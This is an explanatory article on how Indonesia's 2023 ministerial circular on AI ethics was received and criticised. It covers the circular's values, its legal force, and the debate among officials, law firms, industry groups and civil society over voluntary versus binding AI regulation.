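# Reception and criticism of Indonesia's 2023 circular on AI ethics

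## What the circular says and what legal force it has

Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on the ethics of artificial intelligence is a short guideline from Indonesia's communications ministry (then called Kominfo, and Komdigi since 2024). The minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, signed it on 19 December 2023 and presented it to the press three days later. It contains nine ethical values for companies and public bodies that work with AI, and a list of duties. Because it states expected conduct but sets no penalties of its own, it is what lawyers call soft law.

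### Why the ministry acted in December 2023

Budi Arie had run the ministry for five months. A former journalist, he led Projo, a volunteer organisation that campaigned for President Joko Widodo in 2014 and 2019. Widodo appointed him in July 2023, after the previous minister, Johnny G. Plate, was arrested in a corruption case. Budi Arie's deputy, Nezar Patria, gave much of the public explanation while the ministry drafted the circular.

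Nezar's reasons for the circular fill much of Kominfo Next's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the November issue of the ministry's magazine. He said 22.1% of Indonesian workers already used AI, and he worried about biased algorithms, lost jobs, leaks of personal data and deepfakes. He put the number of deepfake videos worldwide in 2023 at 95,820, up 550% since 2019. With a general election due in February 2024, he also cited a survey by UNESCO and Ipsos in which more than 80% of respondents in countries about to vote thought disinformation had already affected their politics. At the launch, Budi Arie added an economic reason, forecasting that AI would add up to $1 trillion to Southeast Asia's output by 2030, $366 billion of it in Indonesia, according to the state news agency ANTARA (2023).

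The main model was UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 member states had adopted. Nezar also pointed to Singapore's governance framework, China's new rules on generative AI and the European Union's AI Act, which was then unfinished. The Indonesian news site VOI reported in *Following the Footsteps of Other Countries* that he said the draft came out of talks with industry, startups, academics, researchers and UNESCO.

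The minister seems to have been undecided about the legal form until very late. Nezar had been speaking of a circular for weeks, but on 13 December, six days before the signing, Budi Arie told reporters that the guideline would be either a circular or a ministerial regulation, which is a stronger instrument. He called it "just a starter" and said the ministry would adjust the regulatory level later, as Maharso and Alfarizi (2023) reported in *Kominfo Ministry to Launch Ethical Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* for the magazine Tempo.

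### Whom it addresses

The draft that circulated in early December covered only businesses registered under KBLI 62015, the Indonesian classification code for AI-based programming. According to Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a lawyers' summary of that draft, its purpose was to help those businesses write their internal policies on data and AI ethics. The final text covered a far larger group because it added public and private electronic system operators, meaning any public body or private company that runs a website, app or other electronic service in Indonesia. Budi Arie said it applied to foreign platforms operating in the country and named Meta and Google, according to VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023).

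It is hard to say how far the addition extends the circular's reach. The law firm HBT, in *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*, reads it as covering only operators that engage in AI-based programming. On that reading, the circular covers a bank that writes its own credit-scoring model but may not cover one that rents a chatbot from a supplier. But the circular defines the "implementation" of AI to include research, product development, marketing and use, which would cover the second bank too. The definition of AI is little help. HBT translates it as a form of programming on a computer device that carries out precise data processing or analysis, and calls it broader than the definitions in the EU, Australia and Singapore. Taken literally, it would cover much ordinary accounting software.

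### The nine values

The technology magazine InfoKomputer printed the operative text in Indonesian. In condensed translation the values are these:

| Value | What the circular asks of those who provide AI |
|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Heed equality, justice and peace when producing information or innovation for the common good |
| Humanity | Protect human rights, social relations, people's beliefs and their opinions |
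| Security | Keep users and data safe, and put users' rights first so that nobody suffers harm |
| Accessibility | Avoid discrimination; every user has the same right of access to AI-based technology |
| Transparency | Be open about the data behind the technology, to prevent its misuse |
| Credibility and accountability | Information that AI produces must be trustworthy, and someone must be able to answer for it, once it reaches the public |
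| Personal data protection | Ensure the protection that existing legislation requires |
| Sustainable development and environment | Weigh the effects on people, the environment and other living things |
| Intellectual property | Respect intellectual property rights as existing legislation protects them |

The verbs in the circular's nine entries vary in strength. Five entries open with *perlu* ("needs to"), as in "needs to pay attention to". Only two, on credibility and personal data, use the stricter *harus* ("must"). The entry on intellectual property makes AI "subject to" the relevant principles. The ministry expressly referred to existing legislation only for personal data and intellectual property, so some of the circular's firmest wording covers matters on which other laws already bind companies.

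Under the circular's transparency principle, operators "can" give access to users who are entitled to know how a developer handles data, but they are not obliged to. At the launch, Nezar illustrated the principle with a product whose maker declares that generative AI produced it. However, the entry on transparency concerns the data that go into a system and does not mention labelling the output.

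The list of values also changed between the draft and the signed circular. The draft had six values, the fourth of which was democracy. The final list drops democracy, puts accessibility fourth, and adds personal data protection, sustainable development and intellectual property. Press reports of the launch gave even shorter lists. *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* (Susanto, 2023), an article in the business newspaper Kontan, named only the values Budi Arie stressed, which were inclusivity, accessibility, security, humanity, and credibility and accountability.

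### The duties

After the values, the circular has two more lists, one on implementation and one on responsibility. Under implementation, companies and operators are to run AI according to ethics and their codes of conduct, use it to support human activity, and protect data privacy. Developers share responsibility for educating the public about ethics and social questions as well as technical skills. The government, providers and users are to supervise AI together. The stated purpose of this supervision is to prevent misuse of AI that breaks legislation, so no one is assigned to supervise conduct that violates one of the nine values but breaks no law.

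The circular gives its addressees seven responsibilities. They should protect the public, particularly in the use of data; prevent racism and other acts that harm people; use AI to improve innovation and problem-solving; meet the regulatory obligations that apply to AI; prevent harm by informing users, the ministry or the public about the technology they develop; and attend to risk and crisis management. They must also ensure that AI does not serve "as a determiner of policy and/or a maker of decisions concerning humanity", which is the duty commentators quote most readily.

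English summaries soften the circular's rule on policies and decisions "concerning humanity" (*menyangkut kemanusiaan*). HBT writes that AI should not be the *sole* determinant of them, and other lawyers use the same word, but the Indonesian text that InfoKomputer printed has no equivalent of "sole". If AI may not be the sole determinant, a welfare office can let a model rank applicants as long as an official signs off on the list. Without the qualifier, a ranking that in effect settles who gets the money looks forbidden even if an official signs off. The lawyers' version is probably closer to what the ministry intended, since the implementation list describes AI as a support for human work. But the circular does not define "concerning humanity", and a reader could apply the phrase to hiring and lending or limit it to matters of life and death. The draft's wording, that companies should ensure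 AI did not replace human existence, was even vaguer.

### A circular's place in Indonesian law

Indonesia ranks its legislation by statute. The Republic of Indonesia's *Law Number 12 of 2011 on Legislation Making* (2011) defines legislation as written rules that contain generally binding legal norms and that an authorised institution or official makes through a set procedure. Article 7 then gives the ladder, from the top:

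1. the 1945 Constitution
2. decisions of the People's Consultative Assembly
3. statutes, and emergency regulations that stand in for them
4. government regulations
5. presidential regulations
6. provincial regulations
7. regency and municipal regulations

The hierarchy of legislation does not include ministerial regulations. Article 8 still recognises them, among other types of legislation, and makes them binding if higher legislation orders them or if the issuer has the authority to make them.

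*Kedudukan Surat Edaran Menteri Dalam Hierarki Peraturan Perundang-Undangan* (Yusdheaputra, 2023), a legal article on ministerial circulars in general published eleven months before the AI circular, argues that they do not fall under Article 8. That article covers *peraturan* (regulations), which need a delegation or grant of rule-making power, whereas a circular rests on officials' discretion to run their own departments. Yusdheaputra therefore classes it as a policy rule: a written statement of how the administration means to act, addressed chiefly to officials, which reaches the public only indirectly and may not contradict the legislation above it. The paper is inconsistent on one point, since it grants that policy rules do in substance regulate and bind the public, but its conclusion is clear. In *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, Nandini, a legislative drafter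 in the ministry's Legal Bureau, also places the AI circular outside the hierarchy. Nandini gives it "limited normative force" for that reason and because it contains no sanctions, but defends it as a stopgap.

A ministerial regulation, which Budi Arie was still considering on 13 December, would have been binding but could not have set criminal penalties, because Article 15 of the same law reserves criminal provisions for statutes and regional regulations.

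### Does it bind the companies it addresses?

VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding* reports that Budi Arie told a press conference on 22 December, "This SE [circular] is not legally binding, because it is ethical." Earlier that month, Nezar had similarly said that the draft had no sanctions because it was a normative guideline.

Three weeks later Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, one of the country's large law firms, published a slightly different reading for its clients. *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) agreed that a circular is not an official form of regulation, but inferred from this that a circular is internal and binds only its specific addressees. It listed the addressees of this circular as KBLI 62015 businesses and the two kinds of electronic system operator, and advised that those carrying out AI programming must develop and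 apply internal guidelines on AI ethics.

The inference works well for a normal circular, in which a minister writes to subordinates who must comply because they work for the minister. But this circular is also addressed to private companies, which have no such duty to obey the minister, and naming them as addressees does not create one. On Yusdheaputra's account of where circulars get their force, the minister's position is therefore the stronger one. Public operators are a harder case because some of them are government offices, though not necessarily ones that answer to the communications minister.

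The firm's "must" may, however, reflect Ministry Regulation No. 3 of 2021, which is binding, unlike the circular. It requires KBLI 62015 businesses to prepare and implement an internal policy on data and AI ethics. These businesses therefore already needed a policy, and the circular suggested what to put in it. The operators whom the ministry added between the draft and the final text had no such duty under the KBLI 62015 rules, so the circular gave them only guidance.

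The two readings differ less in practice than on paper. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners also described the government's approach as soft law and reported that the ministry acknowledged it had no real enforcement power under the circular until there was a binding regulation. Later surveys by lawyers support the minister's reading. Tomofuji (2025) calls the circular a non-binding guideline without concrete compliance requirements or sanctions in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists it under principles, studies and recommendations in a list of Indonesian AI rules that runs to June 2026.

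### What Budi Arie promised

Budi Arie described the circular as "not binding", but when asked about violations, the ministry pointed to two statutes already in force, the ITE Law on electronic information and transactions and the PDP Law on personal data. Some reports described this more loosely than the minister did. ANTARA (2023), in its English service, wrote that companies found violating the circular could still face sanctions under the applicable regulations. The minister was quoted as saying only that the circular is a guideline, and that the development and use of AI must therefore comply with laws such as those two. On that wording, a company that ignores the circular but breaks neither statute would not face sanctions under them. In November, Nezar had asked whether existing rules, including the ITE Law, were an adequate response to the disruption AI was causing, and had offered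 the circular as a useful step in the meantime.

The minister, Budi Arie, also called the circular a "bridge" to a more comprehensive law and said the ministry would start preparing a legally binding AI regulation "in the near future". These may be two separate promises, because a law needs the approval of the House of Representatives and a government, presidential or ministerial regulation does not. HBT understood at the time that the ministry was proposing a comprehensive regulation while the National Research and Innovation Agency drafted a presidential one. Budi Arie used both terms without saying which he meant to deliver first.

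Budi Arie said the statute would wait because the country was heading into an election. Once the new legislature had formed, the ministry would take the bill to the *Prolegnas*, the national list of planned laws. Law No. 12 of 2011 partly supported this timing, since it has the five-year list drawn up at the start of each House's term, but it did not strictly require him to wait. Article 23 lets the president propose a bill outside the list if the House's legislative body and the law minister agree that the matter is nationally urgent. Budi Arie left the ministry on 20 October 2024, and both promises passed to his successor, Meutya Hafid.

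## The case for a voluntary circular

On 19 January 2024, a month after the signing, deputy minister Nezar Patria told a forum on AI ethics in Jakarta that many people had asked the ministry what use a circular was. He called it "soft regulation" that could perhaps serve as a guide and as a base for higher-level rules later, according to VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations* (2024). He had defended the draft in similar terms in early December, when he denied that the ministry had sought the weakest possible measure, according to The Star's *AI solutions for Asian consumers* (2023), a reprinted Jakarta Post report. He argued that because technology was moving so fast, the government had to stay open to any development, including a need for binding rules.

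At the January forum he also said that the circular, which has no penalties of its own, could affect sentencing in court, a point InfoKomputer (2024) reported at more length. If someone who misused AI were tried under the ITE Law, the PDP Law or the Copyright Law, the judge could consider the circular's ethical values. The penalty would be lighter if the defendant had respected them and heavier if not.

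The idea is ingenious, but it works only when someone has also broken a law. If a lender's model rejects every applicant from a poor district, that appears to breach the circular's accessibility value, but a judge could not weigh the breach at trial unless the lender had also broken a statute. Even then, the judge could ignore the circular, because it addresses companies and operators, not courts.

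Wahyudi Djafar, then executive director of ELSAM, a Jakarta human rights organisation, supported Nezar at the forum. Wahyudi thought the circular was a useful lesson in responding to AI in proper stages, and said it could help the economy by protecting citizens from the technology's risks. Nezar said the next stage would be a ministerial regulation on AI governance. It would cover many more fields, so the ministry would open the discussion to everyone with a stake in it.

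### The Legal Bureau's argument

The fullest official defence comes from Nandini of the ministry's Legal Bureau, in written answers to a university student. Nandini, who calls soft law a "regulatory shock absorber", argues that AI changes quickly while legislation takes a long time to write. In December 2023 Indonesia had no AI rules, and proper ones were some way off. A circular could give companies direction in the meantime because it is outside the hierarchy of legislation and does not have to go through the same long procedure. Her reason for choosing a circular is therefore what critics consider its main defect.

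She also responds to the suspicion that a circular is an improvised instrument. A 2021 National Archives regulation on official documents recognises circulars as a way for the head of an institution to give directions, which in her view makes this one legitimate, orderly and open to audit. This is not enough to support her case, because rules on official documents do not settle whether a circular is a suitable way to guide private companies. One of the benefits she lists, "internal alignment", has little to do with private companies.

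Nandini concedes that the circular has limited force and no sanctions, and writes that it does not replace binding legislation. By then, the ministry was drafting two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics.

She writes that Indonesia needs the ethics regulation because the country does not yet have a national, systematic ethics guideline. This further concession, perhaps unintended, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the circular had filled the gap. She may mean only that the circular is too short and general to count as systematic, which is fair, but that would mean it only partly filled the gap.

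The claim of flexibility has a similar problem. A minister can rewrite a circular far more easily than parliament can amend a statute, which should be an advantage with AI. Yet when the student asked what other AI rules the ministry was preparing, Nandini named the two presidential regulations and did not mention revising the circular.

### The lawyers who approved

Assegaf Hamzah & Partners praised the voluntary approach more warmly than anyone else outside government. In January 2024 the firm wrote that the government deserved praise for stepping in early. It considered ethical guidelines "appropriate for now" and in line with practice elsewhere, because they gave developers principles to follow without curbing a young industry's creativity. The firm was assessing both the circular and a code of conduct for financial technology companies that the Financial Services Authority had published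 the same month.

"For now" implies that stricter rules may come, and the firm thought regulators should look to customers for signs of when they were needed. This works tolerably well when the customer is the one harmed, as when a chatbot gives its user bad advice. But the people AI harms are often not customers. A job applicant rejected by a screening model has bought nothing from the company that made it, and may never learn that a model was involved.

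The firm also wanted more detail on intellectual property. It found no clear Indonesian rule on using other people's works as training data, or on who is the author or owner of a model's output. The circular's entry on the subject refers companies to existing law, which is little help on these questions. The firm therefore asked the Ministry of Law and Human Rights to follow up the circular with a concrete guideline.

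HBT was slightly less enthusiastic. It called the circular and the financial code a "significant proactive step" that laid the groundwork for comprehensive regulation, but noted that Indonesia was at an early stage compared with other countries. Australia had published its ethics framework in 2019, and Singapore had released model governance frameworks and toolkits in 2020. HBT compared the ethical values and found Singapore's "more focused and practical" than those of Indonesia, the European Union or Australia.

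HBT's criticism is compatible with keeping the circular voluntary. Singapore's frameworks are voluntary too, but they come with AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own systems. Under the circular, AI should heed "equality, justice and peace", but Indonesian developers have no comparable toolkit for checking their systems. HBT's comparison suggests that the ministry could have made the circular much more useful without adding sanctions.

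The Indonesian law firm ABNR still described the approach favorably in a 2025 guide from the legal publisher Chambers, writing that it left room for flexibility in developing AI and let the government "wait and see" before deciding which measures to take.

### What industry has asked for

Comment on the circular from Indonesian technology companies or their trade associations is hard to find. The closest available is the reaction of two cybersecurity figures to the draft, reported in The Star. Pratama Persadha, who chairs the research centre CISSReC, liked the point that AI should not replace all human workers. He wanted the guideline to cover developers who build on other companies' models, and to address the general public as well as businesses. Ardi Sutedja, chairman of the Indonesia Cyber Security Forum, thought the government still had a lot to explore first, because the country's technology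 industry consisted mostly of AI consumers. He asked what kind of regulation Indonesia needed.

Industry has said much more about the rules meant to follow the circular. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, commented in August 2025 on the ministry's draft AI ethics guideline. It asked the government to state clearly that the guideline was non-binding and voluntary.

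BSA's immediate concern was that it could not tell whether the draft was meant to be binding. The draft exempted national defence, national security and non-commercial uses, and BSA pointed out that a voluntary document hardly needs exemptions. BSA said that if the government did mean to bind companies, it should say so and hold several rounds of consultation. This is a sound criticism of the drafting, but it does not apply to the circular itself, because Budi Arie had made its status clear.

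In the rest of its submission, BSA asked Indonesia to adopt the OECD's definition of AI so that companies working in many countries would face compatible rules. It wanted commitments to fall mainly on high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care, rather than on software that sorts files or fills in forms. It also wanted the guideline to divide responsibility by role, because the company that trains a model knows about the data, while the company that uses it knows what happens to customers. The circular gives everyone it addresses the same list of duties, without distinguishing by risk or role.

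BSA also asked the ministry to remove incident reporting, even from a voluntary guideline. It gave the example of a security incident in an AI system that helps run a dam. The operator may already have to notify several cybersecurity and infrastructure regulators, and BSA argued that a separate AI report would add cost with little benefit. If the ministry kept the reporting provision, BSA wanted it limited to high-risk systems whose failure causes serious physical damage, a safety risk or bodily injury.

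The dam is a convenient example because the harm is physical. A hiring model that discriminates against women causes no physical damage and may not trigger a cybersecurity report, so BSA's fallback would not require anyone to report it, even though BSA lists hiring as a high-risk use.

By June 2026 the ministry had sent drafts of the two presidential regulations to the State Secretariat, and Juwita reported in The Jakarta Post that American technology companies were pressing the government (*Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, 2026). Some of these companies had also helped with the drafting. Wahyudi Djafar told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the roadmap regulation (*Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes*, 2026). Wahyudi, who had praised the circular in 2024, wrote parts of that draft and sits on the government's AI task force.

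The US Chamber of Commerce had published a version of the American business case a month earlier, after leading a mission to the region. Writing for the Chamber about the roadmap regulation, Torres and Llewellyn (2026) asked for oversight proportionate to risk and warned that prescriptive mandates would stifle innovation before it produced results. They wanted continuing talks with industry rather than one-off consultations, and trials of new rules in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. They linked these requests to investment and to Indonesia's bid to join the OECD.

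But the Chamber's case is for light rules rather than for staying with voluntary guidance. Torres and Llewellyn welcomed the presidential regulation as "timely and strategically important" because a single framework could replace what they called fragmented reliance on general digital statutes. They wrote that businesses need clear rules before they can invest with confidence. The circular does not provide that clarity, because lawyers are unsure which companies it covers.

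Commenting on the same two drafts, KORIKA, an Indonesian AI association, asked the government to be careful with sanctions, VOI reported in *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*.

### How long a stopgap can last

Nandini's argument about speed supports the circular as a temporary measure, so it weakens the longer a permanent one takes. The argument was reasonable in December 2023, when the ministry went from a public draft to a signed circular within the month. Budi Arie's late interest in a ministerial regulation counts slightly against the argument, since it suggests that he did not consider the binding option hopelessly slow. But he may have been optimistic, because a month later Nezar said the ministry was only starting to prepare the regulation.

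The ministry later turned to the presidential regulations, which were delayed. In late August 2025, Nezar still expected a draft in September, according to VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025). In October, the government postponed the rules to 2026. In July 2026, Nezar said that the draft awaited the president's approval and that a dedicated AI law would follow, as MLex reported in *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). On 20 October, Wicaksono (2026), in *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*, still described the ethics rules and the roadmap as in preparation.

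The statute is further off. On 17 November 2026, almost 35 months after the circular, a commission of the House of Representatives proposed an AI bill for the 2027 list of planned laws. Its deputy chairman, Dave Laksono, said that Indonesia still had no such law and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, according to *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026). The head of the House's legislative body replied that the bill could go on the short-term list only if the required academic paper already existed, and would otherwise have to wait for the medium-term list.

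The circular is not much of a stopgap if it has to last three years. Despite the delay, AI programming businesses can still use it to write the internal ethics policy that they must have anyway, but it seems to have little value as interim cover for everyone else. In October 2025 Meutya Hafid, Budi Arie's successor, advised government institutions not to use AI until they had their own internal rules, as Asia News Network reported in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*. The circular was addressed partly to public bodies that run electronic systems, so the minister evidently did not think it was enough for them.

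Nezar has another argument, which the delay weakens less. Speaking at Gadjah Mada University, he said the ministry was using soft regulation while it watched how AI developed in industry, according to the university. He has since warned against regulating "in a reactionary way" while the technology is still taking shape in health, education, transport and finance, as VOI reported in *Nezar Patria*. If the aim is to learn before legislating, three years of waiting could be useful.

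The case for a voluntary circular depends on whether the ministry can learn anything from it. The circular asks companies to inform users, the ministry or the public about the technology they develop, so a company that posts a notice on its website has arguably complied, even if it never contacts the ministry. Incident reports would be an obvious remedy, but BSA asked the ministry to remove them from the next guideline.

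## The case for binding rules

Wahyudi Djafar of ELSAM welcomed the circular at a forum in January 2024 and was asking for legally binding rules by June. The two positions were largely compatible, because in January he had praised the circular as one stage among several. At the same forum, Nezar Patria told reporters that he wanted a binding ministerial regulation before President Widodo's term ended that October, as Juwita (2024) reported in *Indonesia looking to introduce binding AI regulation this year*. ELSAM spent the following months arguing about what that regulation should contain.

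### What ELSAM wanted in the rules

In March, ELSAM, the ministry and the philosophy faculty of Gadjah Mada University (UGM) held a public discussion on the need for AI regulation. UGM reported that the faculty's dean, Siti Murtiningsih, called for laws on AI ethics that drew on several disciplines.

Wahyudi was more specific at a journalism workshop with Microsoft on 6 May, where he said the new rules had to cover general principles, industry development, categories of risk, and institutions, according to Kompas' *The Government will issue a Presidential Regulation and Ministerial Regulation* (2024). The circular deals properly only with the first. He also gave an economic reason for going beyond ethical guidelines, arguing that Indonesia had to become part of the technology industry instead of remaining a market for it. His example was obliging companies to train people in AI, which a circular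 could only suggest.

Wahyudi called for "legally binding" regulation at another forum, which ELSAM held with the ministry and Microsoft. He described the circular as a reference for developing and using AI, and proposed continuing the process with something binding. He cited the European Union, South Korea and Brazil. VOI's article, *ELSAM Submits AI Regulation Proposal That Is More Binded To Kominfo*, is undated, but *The Urgency of AI Regulation for Developing Countries* (Nugraha and Shinta D, 2024) dates a forum of the same title to 26 June 2024.

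Only the EU had adopted its law, while the South Korean and Brazilian bills were still before their parliaments. His examples therefore showed where legislation was heading, but not yet that it worked. He valued the EU's AI Act for identifying the parties involved in using AI, giving each of them responsibilities and providing for enforcement. The circular identifies those parties only loosely and does very little to assign them responsibilities or provide for enforcement.

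ELSAM intended its recommendations, which ranged from definitions to sanctions, for the ministerial regulation that the ministry still hoped to finish that year. Neither account describes the sanctions. ELSAM wanted a concrete definition of AI in line with those used abroad. The definition matters more in a binding rule than in a circular, because if the circular's definition covers ordinary accounting software, a regulation that copied it would impose legal duties on the makers of that software. ELSAM also proposed a regulatory sandbox so that the rules would not stifle innovation.

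Microsoft took part in all four events and evidently did not openly oppose Wahyudi's push for binding rules, although agreeing that there should be a regulation is much easier than agreeing on its contents.

### Civil society turns to the later drafts

Any comment by SAFEnet on the circular itself is hard to find. Its criticism appears in two papers on the rules meant to follow the circular.

The first paper, *Kertas Posisi Masyarakat Sipil* ("civil society position paper"), is about the national AI roadmap and is dated July 2025 (Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana, 2025). It lists 17 organisations as contributors rather than signatories, among them ELSAM, SAFEnet, the Alliance of Independent Journalists, the magazine Tempo and the Wikimedia Foundation. It presents its main recommendations as a consensus of the civil society groups involved. SAFEnet, ICT Watch and the digital rights group EngageMedia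 also sat on four of the seven working groups in the ministry's roadmap task force.

The groups wanted to combine law with voluntary measures, an approach they took from the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. The main binding element would be human rights due diligence. A company would have to look for ways its AI system might harm people's rights, act to prevent or reduce that harm, track the results and report on them publicly. Whether a company had this duty would depend partly on its size and revenue. The duty would take full effect only after a preparatory period, during which companies would assess themselves voluntarily. Self-assessment could also cover systems that the law did not class as high-risk.

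Pamungkas and colleagues credited self-regulation with fairly high compliance and low cost to the state. In their plan, unlike in the circular, the voluntary stage prepares companies for a specific legal duty.

The groups also proposed a presumption of liability, under which a company pays compensation unless it can prove that it was not negligent. Claimants normally have to prove that the other party was at fault, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a model that only the company can examine. The groups wanted to base the presumption on Indonesia's 1999 Consumer Protection Law, but admitted that the law assumes a simple sale from producer to consumer and fits poorly when many companies contribute to one system. The law may also do little for people who are not customers, such as rejected job applicants.

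The English edition, *Civil Society Position Paper* (2025), recommends that public bodies assess the data protection risks before an AI system processes personal data, and that AI policy be independent of the state's security agenda. The groups count the military and the police among high-risk users of AI. Binding rules written by the government might not restrain those users, since the ministry's draft ethics guideline of August 2025 exempted national defence and security.

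### The incident-reporting paper of 2026

Ramzy M. of SAFEnet drafted the second paper in September 2026. EngageMedia and one independent contributor took part, as did individuals from the feminist group PurpleCode Collective, the press legal aid group LBH Pers and the German development agency GIZ. They too are contributors, not signatories. The paper addresses the implementing rules that the ministry is preparing under the draft presidential regulation on AI ethics and offers replacement wording article by article.

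To show that binding rules are needed, the groups cite a media-monitoring project that has recorded at least 123 incidents in Indonesia since 2022, affecting 162 people. A count drawn from media reports probably misses many cases, especially those where the victim never learned that AI was involved.

The ministry's draft gives the right to complain to users, whom it defines as people who operate an AI system or AI-based service directly. Ramzy M.'s most important change would extend that right to anyone the system affects, directly or indirectly, such as a rejected job applicant. A company would have to acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours, give a substantive reply within ten working days and resolve it within 30 days, with one extension. It would have to report a serious incident, such as a death or widespread disruption of public services, to a director general within 72 hours, even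 if nobody had complained. It would also have to keep records of the system's inputs, outputs and model version for at least five years.

Ramzy M. would require both an AI report and a cybersecurity report when an incident falls under both sets of rules. His definition of an incident covers discrimination, breaches of privacy and lost income as well as physical harm. BSA requested almost the reverse when it asked the ministry to drop incident reporting.

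The paper also proposes a meaning for the circular's undefined phrase about decisions "concerning humanity". Under Ramzy M.'s wording, an AI output could not be the sole basis for a decision that has legal effects or significantly affects someone's rights or livelihood. Such decisions would include those on access to health care, education and financial services, and on the pay and discipline of people who earn their income through apps. Anyone affected could demand a review by a person with the power to reverse the decision, and would receive written reasons within 14 days.

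The proposed articles are detailed but contain no fines. If a complaint proved justified, the company would have to correct the system and reverse the decision within 90 days, and people harmed could sue, individually or collectively. The groups seem to have trusted deadlines, records and lawsuits more than penalties from the ministry.

### The legal scholars

Rianthi and Kurniawan (2025), of Universitas Pendidikan Nasional in Bali, asked in *Problems of Legal Certainty in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether a business could tell from the circular what it may do with AI and what it would be held responsible for. They used what Indonesian lawyers call normative legal research, comparing the circular with the PDP Law, general legal principles and foreign rules. They did not interview companies or study court cases.

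They concluded that it could not, first because the circular lacks the binding force of a law or government regulation. Second, it does not settle whether the software maker, the company using an AI system or the system's operator is responsible when the system makes a mistake. They also found no rules for particular industries. For example, the circular does not tell banks whether a model's output is a valid legal basis for a credit decision, or how to protect a customer when an automated identity check goes wrong. They contrasted the circular with the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and sets out legal responsibilities and security standards.

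Rianthi and Kurniawan's claims about the consequences of uncertainty are weaker. They argued that it would make companies hesitate to invest in AI, but also feel freer to misuse it. Both could be true of different companies, but the article gives no Indonesian example of either. It is also careless in places. It gets the circular's title wrong, and a footnote to a sentence about the circular's aims cites an article on the circular economy. These errors do not affect the point about liability, which anyone can check against the circular's text.

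*The directions of limiting the use of artificial intelligence through regulation* (2025), a socio-legal conference paper by researchers in Indonesia and Germany, concerns Indonesian law in general. The researchers found that Indonesia had no institution to supervise AI and no national AI standard, and they recommended legislation with separate limits for each sector. They also stated that no instrument regulated the ethics of AI in Indonesia, although the ministry had issued its circular two years earlier. A generous reading is that they do not count a non-binding letter as regulation. Their main example, a ban on scientific papers written by AI, is weak support for binding rules because universities would struggle to prove a breach.

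### Press reports and press opinion

Much of the news coverage relayed the ministry's position. Antara's *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI* covered the launch by reporting Budi Arie's explanation that AI needed governance if people were to use it safely and productively. VOI reported his statement that violations would fall under existing laws. These reports are evidence of what the minister said, but not of press approval for the circular.

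Eight days after the signing, Hadi (2023) reported in the Jakarta Post article *Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say* that analysts thought the circular would fail because it was not binding. They wanted the government to concentrate on more basic legislation, such as the cybersecurity bill. Other experts told the paper that the circular was a crucial step towards binding rules. Both groups wanted such rules but disagreed about whether the circular brought them closer. The long delay since then supports the critics' view, though it does not prove that Indonesia would have legislated sooner without a circular.

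In February 2024, the paper also published Janitra Haryanto's opinion article *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*. Haryanto called the circular "a strategic move" and compared it to Singapore's voluntary guideline on generative AI, but he thought it revealed little about how Indonesia would govern AI later. He wanted the government to choose a lead institution and suggested borrowing the risk categories of the EU's AI Act.

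His concern about institutions was well founded. The National Research and Innovation Agency was leading work on a presidential regulation, the Financial Services Authority had issued its own voluntary guideline for financial technology companies, and the National Cyber and Encryption Agency was preparing separate ethical standards. Many people nonetheless assumed that the communications ministry would be in charge.

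By 2025 The Jakarta Post's news reports treated the circular as something to replace. *Slow regulation raises concerns over Indonesia's AI push* (2025) described it as a temporary guideline. The newspaper's editorial board went further in September 2026, when *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) called reliance on executive orders and administrative decrees alone "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential." That criticism would apply to the planned presidential regulations as well as to the circular. ELSAM had made a more modest demand in June 2024, which a binding ministerial regulation would have met.

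### Which complaints a binding text would answer

The critics often run several complaints together, and they were not all judging the same document.

| Complaint | Critics of the circular | Critics of later drafts, or of Indonesian AI rules in general |
|---|---|---|
| Not binding | Analysts in Hadi; Rianthi and Kurniawan | — |
| No sanctions | — | ELSAM, which proposed sanctions for the ministerial regulation |
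| Vague values | Rianthi and Kurniawan | Ramzy M., on definitions in the draft implementing rules |
| No assignment of liability | Rianthi and Kurniawan | Pamungkas and colleagues, on the roadmap |
| No risk tiers | Haryanto; Rianthi and Kurniawan | BSA, on the draft ethics guideline |
| No supervisor | Haryanto, on the missing lead institution | *The directions of limiting the use of artificial intelligence through regulation* |

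If the ministry had accepted a slower procedure and copied the circular word for word into a ministerial regulation, companies would have had a legal duty to follow it. That would have answered the analysts who objected that the circular was not binding. But the regulation would still have contained no penalties, because the circular has none. The ministry would have had to write administrative sanctions separately, and criminal penalties would have needed a statute. On this point, the Jakarta Post's editorial board has a stronger case than critics who would accept any binding instrument.

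Vagueness would become a bigger problem in a binding regulation, because a company cannot easily show that it has met a legal duty to heed "equality, justice and peace". The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners set out to elaborate the nine values in its *Client Update* (2024), but its entries on the first four do little more than restate them. Their one change is to use "must" for all four, although the Indonesian text uses the strict *harus* only for credibility and personal data. The difference hardly matters in a guideline, but in a regulation a company could defend itself by arguing that *perlu* ("needs to") creates no obligation.

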